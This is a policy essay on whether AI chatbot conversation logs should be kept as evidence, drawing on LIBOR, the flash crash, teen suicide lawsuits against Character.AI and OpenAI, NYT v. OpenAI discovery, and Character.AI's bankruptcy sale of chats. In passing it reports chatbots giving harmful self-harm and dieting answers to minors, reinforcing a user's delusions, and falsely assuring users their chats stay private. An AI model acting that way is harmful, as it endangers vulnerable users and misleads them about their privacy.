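The amount of evidence that deletion would destroy depends on where investigators usually find it. In the big financial cases, they got it from the archives of banks and exchanges. In the chatbot cases, much of the evidence came from the phones and accounts of teenagers who had died. In a study of grocery prices, volunteers produced the evidence themselves.

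### Traders' messages

LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other, and it determined the payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day an employee at each bank, called a submitter, sent in an estimate of that bank's rate. Traders whose profits depended on the average asked submitters to adjust their estimates slightly up or down, often by email or chat.

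In 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared banks' LIBOR submissions with the cost of insuring their debt and found several suspiciously low. This pattern didn't prove that anyone had cheated, because a slightly low estimate might be honest. Messages to the submitters were much harder to explain as honest. When Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays in June 2012, it counted at least 173 requests to the bank's submitters about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. American regulators had begun their inquiries in 2008, when the oldest of these messages were about three years old.

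Currency traders at rival banks used chat rooms, one of them called "The Cartel", to share information about customers' orders and coordinate their trades around a daily benchmark. In November 2014 British and American regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion. The British regulator's findings went back to January 2008, more than five years before its investigation began.

Retention duties probably explain only some of the evidence in these cases, which supporters of full capture often cite. Britain first required firms to record calls and keep electronic messages about trades in March 2009, and firms had to keep those records for only six months. Submitting a LIBOR rate was not a regulated activity there until 2013, and the rule on messages did not cover ordinary currency trades. American rules covered staff of broker-dealers, but many of the people involved worked for banks. The banks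 seem to have archived far more than the law required, perhaps because that was easier than sorting messages by subject.

People can disagree about what messages prove even when the set is complete. Two prosecutions ultimately failed for reasons other than missing messages. In 2018 a New York jury acquitted three members of "The Cartel" after prosecutors showed it their chats. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, because the judge had misdirected the jury about LIBOR.

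### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, took almost five months to publish a full explanation. They concluded that one firm's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, had set off the fall in an already volatile market.

American law already required exchanges and brokers to keep records of orders, so the investigators had plenty of data. But the records for shares were scattered across many firms and exchanges, in different formats, and often didn't identify the customer behind an order. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order for American shares and options from start to finish. Firms began reporting to it in 2020. In February 2025, after privacy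 objections, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report the names and addresses of most individual customers. An AI rule that let every deployer choose its own format could leave investigators with the same problem they had in 2010.

The order data later helped uncover misconduct that nobody had asked about at first. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who had placed huge orders that day intending to cancel them. Prosecutors charged him in 2015, after a private trader who had studied the order data alerted regulators, and he pleaded guilty the next year. A summary of the day's trading written in 2010 would probably have left out orders that never led to a trade.

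### The Apple Card

One investigation closely resembles the case of the mortgage lender's two customers. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data from Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, on nearly 400,000 applicants. It reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination, and that men and women with similar credit histories had generally received similar terms.

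The couple could prove that their credit limits differed, but only the bank's data could show whether women in general did worse, and in this case the records helped the company. Federal rules require lenders to keep records of credit applications for 25 months. The card had launched only that August, so the oldest records were about three months old when the complaint appeared, and the bank could not lawfully have deleted any of them.

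### The conversations in *Garcia* and *Raine*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For ten months he had been talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on an app called Character.AI. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reports that his parents had looked through his phone before his death but didn't know to check the app, which they had never heard of. After he died, a detective unlocked the phone with a passcode from his mother, Megan Garcia, and found his last conversation still on the screen. Garcia then reset his account password and recovered some of his other chats. She sent them and his handwritten journal to a lawyer, who filed a lawsuit in October 2024.

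*Litigating Platform Design* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) reports that more and more technology cases now reach discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that through her lawsuit, her lawyers had seen further statements her son made in the minutes before his death. She had not been allowed to read them herself because the company she sued said they were trade secrets. The company had kept these records even though no retention duty required it to.

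Investigators can also use a company's log to check a user's copy of a chat. Character.AI lets users rewrite a chatbot's reply and labels the new version "edited", according to Michigan Public (2024). Lawyers for two families in Texas said that none of the chats in their lawsuit had been edited. In Sewell's case, the company told CBS News that he had rewritten some of the replies to make them more explicit. An investigator could check such claims against a log of the original text, but not against a screenshot that leaves out the label.

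No jury weighed this evidence. By February 2026 the parties had a pending settlement, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

Adam Raine's parents also found his long exchanges with ChatGPT by accident, while looking through his phone after his death in April 2025, The Public's Radio reports. The family's complaint says he first told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in December 2024, so the key messages were at most about four months old.

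In their complaint, Adam's family counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press. Anyone with the conversations can check those numbers. The family also said that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It is less clear where these scores came from. The family sued before discovery, and OpenAI offers a version of its filter to the public, so the lawyers may have run the messages through that version. If they did, the scores show how the filter rates the messages, but not whether the live system flagged them at the time. OpenAI's event logs could show that, and whether anyone at the company had seen a warning.

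OpenAI used the same conversations in its defence. In November 2025 it told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' counts may be accurate. A court could not test OpenAI's argument with only the family's excerpts, and the count of referrals that California's SB 243 requires would not settle it.

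### Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state accuses the company behind Character.AI of misleading the public about the app's safety and exploiting children's data. A state attorney general can demand documents before suing, which a grieving family usually can't, so the case gives some idea of what that power adds.

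Much of the public version of the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), relies on what others had already found. It reproduces chats from the Garcia lawsuit and from a similar one about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died in November 2023. Police had found Character.AI open on her phone as well. The complaint also cites app-store reviews, assessments by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and tests by journalists. In one test, a chatbot gave harmful dieting advice to a reporter whose account listed her age as 16, and a warning appeared only afterwards.

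The rest is harder to judge. In a motion filed with the complaint, Kentucky says that part of its factual basis comes from documents the company produced and marked "confidential". The public version blacks out this material, including several examples of what chatbots told users and the details of complaints that users sent the company in March and June 2025, so the hidden conversations probably came from the company's own files. Kentucky also alleges that the company stored children's chats partly to improve its models, a practice the state wants punished. If the company did store them, that storage preserved some of the evidence for the state's case.

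The attorney general had agreed to these redactions as a condition of getting the documents. The motion argued that without such assurances, companies might be reluctant to produce evidence in the future. The public therefore can't see some of the evidence that only the company had.

### Prices on Instacart

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought Eversight in 2022. Eversight's software helps shops test prices. Two advocacy groups, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, and the news organisation More Perfect Union suspected that Instacart was showing different shoppers different prices and recruited 437 volunteers to find out.

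Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, describe five experiments in September 2025 in which groups of volunteers chose the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Because the volunteers in each group saw the prices at the same moment, price changes during the day could not explain any differences between them. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), researchers helped the volunteers add the items simultaneously, in live tests across four cities.

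Fortune (2025) reported that prices differed for about three-quarters of the 20 items that some 200 of the volunteers checked. Some products had as many as five prices. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reported that the same basket cost between $114.34 and $123.93 at a Safeway near Seattle, and only 8% of the shoppers got the lowest total. The largest difference for a single product was 23%. Consumer Reports' *Investigate Instacart’s AI pricing of groceries* (2025) estimated that the average differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure assumes the household consistently gets the higher prices, which is unlikely if the prices are random.

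Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study appeared, and told the press that it had assigned prices at random, without using shoppers' income or shopping history (Fortune (2025)). The study doesn't contradict this, but it would have had trouble detecting a modest bias. Suppose 50 poorer and 50 richer volunteers check one product, and half of the poorer group see the higher price. A standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 77% of the richer group see the higher price. Pooling many products would help, but a record of which price Instacart assigned to each customer, and why, would show directly whether the assignment was random.

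Government agencies can demand such a list. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. New York's attorney general asked the company about its pricing tests the next month. The tests were only months old, and Instacart presumably still had the data, since a company can't learn from a price experiment without recording who saw which price. By the time of a later inquiry, the data might be gone.

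### Test accounts

Researchers can also invent users instead of recruiting real people like the Instacart volunteers. For a 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, extreme diets and alcohol, as DW describes. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The second test gives a more precise number but is less realistic, because the developers' version can behave differently from the app children use.

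Lawyers also use test accounts to supplement real conversations. Garcia's complaint included chats from a test account whose user claimed to be 13, according to Gizmodo. These showed that other children could have similar experiences, which her son's chats alone could not show. Tests can also check whether a company has fixed a problem. The Kentucky complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report in which researchers got into Character.AI with a false age after the company announced new protections for children.

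In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told senators that platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent testers. A law could remove that uncertainty without requiring anyone to store conversations.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table separates records that a law required someone to keep, records that companies kept for their own reasons, copies held by recipients, and tests by outsiders.

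| Investigation | Kept by legal duty | Kept for business reasons | Recipients' copies | Outside tests | Age of the oldest key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Some messages | Most messages, probably | None | Newspaper's comparison of rates | About 3 years when inquiries began |
| Currency rates | Few messages, probably | Most messages, probably | None | None | Over 5 years when the inquiry began |
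| Flash crash | Order data | None | None | None | Days at first; nearly 5 years when prosecutors charged Sarao |
| Apple Card | Data on applicants | None | The couple's two limits | None | About 3 months |
| *Garcia* | None | Final messages | Chats from phone and account | Account set to age 13 | About 10 months when his mother found the chats |
| *Raine* | None | Chat history, in OpenAI's defence | Chats from phone | None | About 4 months when his parents found the chats |
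| Kentucky | None | Confidential company documents | Chats from families' lawsuits | Tests by journalists and Common Sense Media | Over 2 years when the state sued |
| Instacart | None | Assignment data, if agencies obtain it | None | Volunteers' screenshots | Collected live |
| ChatGPT test accounts | None | None | None | Researchers' chats | Collected live |

A recipient's copy is often enough when the dispute is about one answer, but it shows only how the system treated one person. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had a screenshot of its chatbot telling him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that police often find chats on a suspect's phone and don't need to ask the AI company. It also cites a Washington Post review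 that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases.

Outside tests can show that a chatbot tends to give dangerous answers to children, but a court deciding whether the chatbot contributed to one child's death needs that child's conversation with it.

Records that the law requires can prove both a pattern and what happened to one person, because they include people who never complained. New York could therefore compare hundreds of thousands of applicants after one couple complained. But investigators can only count on such records to contain what the law requires. The flash crash data showed who had sold what, but investigators would have to look in a trader's messages for his reasons.

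Companies' voluntary archives have often been richer, and have supplied some of the most important evidence, including the LIBOR chats and the Russian ads that Facebook had stored. This partly supports opponents of a mandate, since investigators got the evidence without one. But it also weakens the case for deleting by default, which privacy groups want chatbot companies to do. If the banks had deleted chats after 30 days, regulators could still have seen that some LIBOR submissions looked odd, but might never have proved why.

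### Cases that leave few traces

These examples can't show how often investigators find the records they need, because investigations that fail for lack of records rarely become well known. Most harmful conversations may leave no usable copy, but almost every lawsuit would still include one, because lawyers seldom file without it.

The two best-known chatbot lawsuits depended on some luck. Sewell's parents knew his passcode because sharing it was a condition of having the phone, and he had left the app open. If he had closed it or deleted the chats, his mother might never have connected his death with Character.AI. When senators asked Adam's father about the possibility that his family might never have learned what happened, he replied that it "would have been an outrage" (Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*). Instacart's shoppers were even less likely to notice anything. The company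 wrote on its own website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" (Groundwork Collaborative, *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games*).

Sometimes the records exist but the people who need them can't get them. In August 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate relied largely on videos of the chats that Soelberg had posted online, and said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. A duty to keep the records would not have helped the estate without a right to see them.

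Documented record-keeping failures are easier to find where a law required the records, because somebody then has a reason to report that they are missing. In 2002 American regulators were investigating whether banks had published dishonest research on companies to win those companies' business. Five firms paid a combined $8.25 million for failing to keep emails as the rules required. The Canadian radio station that couldn't produce its tape also appears in the public record only because losing the tape was a breach.

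Most chatbot deployers have no duty to keep records of their chatbots' answers. If a customer complains about an answer that the company has already deleted, the regulator may close the case. The FCC counted the indecency complaints it turned away for lack of evidence such as a tape. No regulator seems to publish a similar figure for chatbots. Collecting one would take little effort and would show how often missing records prevent an investigation.

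## Whether preserving logs after a dispute begins is enough

The best-documented test of a preservation order for AI outputs is the lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Times says that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train ChatGPT and that the chatbot sometimes repeats them to users. OpenAI says the training was fair use, which is copying that American law allows without permission. Other publishers have since joined the litigation, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

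The publishers needed to see ChatGPT's outputs to find out how often it repeated their articles. An American company that expects a lawsuit must stop destroying relevant evidence, even before a court orders it to. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations in the normal course of business, but it went on deleting conversations when users asked it to, and the publishers thought it should have stopped.

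### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes about evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order. *Order* (Wang, 2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

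OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider her first order, arguing that the deleted conversations were no different from the billions it kept, so losing them would not affect the case. At the January hearing, Wang had imagined a reader who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such readers delete conversations more often than others, the surviving conversations will make copying look rarer than it was. In a second order, on 16 May, Wang (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not addressed this problem, and left the first order in place.

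In a brief filed a week later, OpenAI (2025) compared the order to stopping all Gmail users from deleting emails because a few might have copied an article. It noted that by the publishers' own estimate, which it considered too high, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. OpenAI proposed keeping future conversations from any account that the publishers could link to copying, though they could hardly identify those accounts without first seeing the conversations. It also proposed giving both sides' experts two random samples, one of the conversations it normally kept and another that included conversations due for deletion.

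Comparing the samples would have tested Wang's concern directly, but OpenAI wanted the publishers to agree to lift the order in return, and they refused. The court later had OpenAI run a sampling exercise on the deletions. The results are blacked out in the public filings, so outsiders still can't tell whether the deleted conversations were different.

### What OpenAI still had to keep

The order lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved an agreement between the two sides, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). It ended OpenAI's continuing duty as of 26 September, so the company could again delete new conversations when users asked.

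OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement gives no end date for this. If an American deleted a conversation in June 2025, OpenAI may still have it, but a conversation she deleted that November is probably gone.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving conversations from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them news sites. This is much closer to the targeted retention that the EU's highest court allows for fighting serious crime. Targeting was possible only because the publishers now knew which accounts they were interested in.

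### Twenty million conversations

Meanwhile, the two sides argued about how much of the surviving material the publishers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million de-identified conversations, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

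In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that seemed relevant. A letter from OpenAI (2025) describes the method as n-gram matching, which looks for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. If the 0.006% estimate applied to the sample, the publishers would have received about 1,200 conversations.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she thought conversations without any of the publishers' text could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. If nearly everybody uses ChatGPT for recipes and computer code, for example, OpenAI can argue that it isn't replacing newspapers. She acknowledged that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations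 to 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing court order restricting how the publishers could use the evidence.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). It also relied on an earlier ruling about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026. He said that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method, and that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, had given their words to the company voluntarily. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

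A search by OpenAI would also have let the company decide what counted as a match, and the publishers couldn't have checked what it missed. The same problem would arise with other outputs. If the mortgage lender handed over only conversations containing the word "complaint", a regulator would miss customers who got worse advice and didn't notice.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

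### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as court papers call the publishers, asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, treat large-scale copying in ChatGPT's answers as proven, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay some of their legal costs. Under the federal rules, a judge can order measures to repair the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. The judge can presume from the loss that the evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

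| Dispute | The court so far | The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted conversations | Ordered OpenAI to keep them from 13 May 2025; no ruling on whether it complied | OpenAI destroyed billions, and some deletions came after the order | Users chose to delete them |
| Internal set of 78 million | Ordered OpenAI to produce it | OpenAI hid a set that it could already search | The set is incomplete, and the publishers could inspect it from April 2025 |
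| Size of the sample | Ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million it had offered | They settled for fewer than 120 million because OpenAI misled them about its technical abilities | Each extra conversation takes more computing and engineering |
| Redactions | Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing | A later version still hides the publishers' names and web addresses | The redactions were "intentionally robust" |

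The accusation about billions of lost conversations covers both deletion and compression. The publishers say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable. They say it also destroyed billions that users had deleted or had held with ChatGPT's history switched off, along with nearly all its logs from software developers. Deletion makes the evidence unrecoverable, while compression only adds cost and delay. OpenAI's own plan for producing the 20 million conversations involved decompressing them.

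The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, more than a million because it had deleted them and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the deletions at 5%, which would make the total closer to 9%. Whether the deletions broke Wang's order depends partly on when they happened, because the continuing duty ended in September 2025 and OpenAI didn't deliver the sample until 15 December. OpenAI still had its ordinary duty to protect evidence throughout that time.

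The publishers also claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order. This is hard to reconcile with the stipulation they signed, which refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". Those tables may still have had gaps. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether and how OpenAI had complied.

The 78 million conversations come from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to test whether ChatGPT repeated protected text. According to the publishers, OpenAI had collected this set by June 2023 and had tools to remove personal details, yet it told the court that searching its logs would require a new, expensive system. OpenAI could have had this set and still been right about its logs, because searching 78 million conversations already in a usable form is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed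 storage. The court may still decide that OpenAI should have mentioned the smaller set.

OpenAI reasonably argues that the set is incomplete. The publishers themselves say it contains no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web articles to answer a question, which is one of the practices they object to. For examples of that practice, they depend mainly on the 20 million conversations.

The first version of that sample contained 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for each conversation. OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Wang criticized the redactions at a hearing but did not rule on sanctions there. She did formally find that OpenAI's objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of its main witness on the logs, and she ordered a second session.

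OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In its formal answer in August, it said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers had misdescribed events and routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled on the sanctions motion by early December 2026. The main question of fair use was also undecided on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

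### Evidence without a retention duty

Critics of mandates can say that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million conversations even though no standing rule had required the company to keep them. According to OpenAI's account of the case, Anthropic was willing to produce five million in separate litigation. Most companies would need to supply far fewer, and a random sample of 20 million is large enough to measure any common pattern.

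The publishers benefited, however, from OpenAI's practice of keeping conversations. Everything in the sample of 20 million dates from at least five months before Wang's order. If OpenAI had already been deleting every conversation after 30 days, her order would have saved nothing from before mid-April 2025. A company that didn't collect all this data would have had little to give the publishers, though Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

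After the Times sued, the publishers waited almost 25 months for a sample of conversations they could begin to use. Supporters of mandates can cite this delay, but it is a weaker argument for a retention duty than it seems, because OpenAI had most of those conversations all along. The two sides spent much of the time arguing about relevance, privacy and whether OpenAI could search its own files. A duty to produce records promptly in a searchable form, like the one American brokers have, might have settled some of those arguments, but a duty only to keep records would not have.

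The deleted conversations are better evidence for a mandate. Nearly 17 months passed between the Times's lawsuit and the order, and OpenAI deleted conversations during that time. If the publishers' 0.006% estimate is right, every billion lost conversations included about 60,000 relevant ones. A judge can tell a jury to assume what the lost conversations contained, which may decide the case, but nobody will find out what ChatGPT told those users.

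Supporters can also argue that Wang's hurried order covered private conversations that users had deleted, even though the case was about newspaper articles. A planned retention duty could cover only certain products and warn users in advance. But a duty covering every chatbot for years would affect far more people than Wang's order did, and for much longer.

### Plaintiffs with fewer resources

Few people who want a chatbot's records could fight for them as the publishers did. By their own count, the dispute over evidence took at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. They hired several law firms and technical experts, who flew across the country to inspect data on OpenAI's computers. A borrower who lost $3,000 by following a chatbot's bad mortgage advice would spend more than that on the first motion.

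The borrower would also need much less data than the publishers. They wanted to measure a pattern across millions of strangers' conversations, so they had to argue about sampling and de-identification. She needs only her own conversations, and requesting them would not invade her privacy. The company may still refuse to provide them, as the estate of Suzanne Adams says OpenAI did.

A regulator is in a better position than either, because it can often demand records without suing first, as Kentucky did, and penalise a company that doesn't cooperate. But the publishers knew from the start what to look for because they had the articles, while a regulator looking for unequal treatment often has nothing comparable to work from.

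## What stored conversations expose people to

Chat histories that could help a regulator are also worth money to a buyer. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It offered nearly all its assets for sale, including users' conversations with chatbots that play friends, lovers, doctors and therapists.

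Character.AI's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that users talk with characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange on its servers. No retention requirement had made it keep the chats, but the case shows what can happen to stored conversations, whether a company chooses to keep them or a rule requires it.

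### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The company split the sale in two. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without any user data. The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, brand, models and chats, at $10 million in cash.

The private chats that Character.AI planned to auction came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and had given some users risk scores. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and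 could resell the data. The company's standard contract for bidders left out these protections and contained none of the nine conditions that states had set in October, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

Users had reason to expect more privacy. The privacy policy said that the company did not sell personal information for money, although it allowed a transfer if somebody bought the company. When asked whether conversations were private, a chatbot replied that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". Smalley (2026) reports that exchange in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, citing a filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on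 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

The date matters because American bankruptcy law applies to the privacy policy in force on the day a company files. If that policy forbids passing on personal data, the company can sell the data only after an independent ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the court has approved it. A company that expects to fail can therefore loosen its policy before filing. The US Trustee's office asked Character.AI to put the earlier versions of its policy on record and show how it had told users about the changes.

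The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her job is to advise the court on what a sale would mean for users' privacy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). She must report before any sale goes through, but the judge makes the decision.

On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. Baig (2026), in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that the chats would move with the app so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts of under-18 users would transfer.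 As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out the children's accounts is a real concession, and the winning bid was still well above the opening one. But the exclusion depends on the company knowing which users are children. If a 14-year-old signed up with an adult's birth date, her conversations would go to the buyer unless the company had worked out her age some other way.

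Privacy advocates disagree about how much protection users keep when a company goes bankrupt. EPIC's *AI Weekly* quotes a lawyer at the privacy group calling bankruptcy a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer, who could change its practices if users consented. The lawyer's claim is too strong, since the ombudsman and the states have already had some influence. But a policy that permits a sale gives users little protection even if it binds the buyer.

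### Chats that are also evidence

Deleting everything before the sale would have protected users from the buyer, but it could have destroyed evidence. The chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Kentucky, for instance, may need the chats and the company's training records to prove that the company secretly used children's disclosures to improve its models. A bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits, but it generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws.

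Fewer families now need the records. At least seven have sued, according to Smalley, but Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the best-known case, Megan Garcia's, ended in October after a settlement. Other parents may not yet know that their child used the app, and the company may have the only copy of their child's records.

The attorneys general asked the court to leave children's chats out of the sale, which would not require the company to delete them. If the sale closes, the old company will still have those chats but no business to pay for storing them. The company didn't explain in its announcement what will happen to them. The court could have an outside custodian hold a sealed copy for the investigations and destroy it when they end. That would be cheaper to arrange before the sale than after the engineers who know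 the system have left.

### Leaks, warrants and advertising

Thieves and strangers can also get stored conversations when a company fails to secure them. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open online without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats in plain text, along with secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not tell users whether anyone else had found it first.

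Companies can also expose conversations without being hacked. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Users had pressed a "share" button, probably to send a link to a friend, and xAI had put each conversation on a public web page that search engines could read. Some included medical questions, and at least one included a password. A retention requirement wouldn't cause this kind of leak, because xAI created these pages when users chose to share their conversations. DeepSeek's leak is more relevant because it came from the kind of log that a retention requirement would make companies keep.

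Police can obtain stored chats from the company that holds them. In October 2025, Forbes described what it believed was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The suspected administrator of a website for child abuse images had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT requests, one of which was for a story in which Sherlock Holmes meets a *Star Trek* character. The warrant required OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts and hand over details about its owner. Investigators identified the suspect mainly from other things he had told the agent.

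Police normally ask a company for a named person's messages, but here they already had the messages and asked the company to identify the user. This works only if the company has kept the text and can search it. Few people will object to police using this method against someone who runs such a site, but the same search could find everyone who asked how to get an abortion in a state that bans it. A retention duty would give police years of conversations to search.

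Conversations with a chatbot also lack the protection people may expect when they talk to a lawyer or doctor. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant, Bradley Heppner, had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to give data to the authorities. Agents had seized the documents from Heppner himself, so a rule making Anthropic delete its copy would not have helped him.

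In the same month, a Michigan judge ruled the opposite way in a civil case. A woman suing her former employer without a lawyer was asked to hand over everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. The judge denied the employer's demand because the material was part of her preparation for the case. That reasoning wouldn't protect a woman who had asked a chatbot about leaving her husband months before either of them thought of going to court. In a divorce, his lawyer would probably demand the chats from her rather than from the chatbot company, because American law often stops communications companies from giving message contents to private litigants. Courts haven't settled whether that law covers chatbots.

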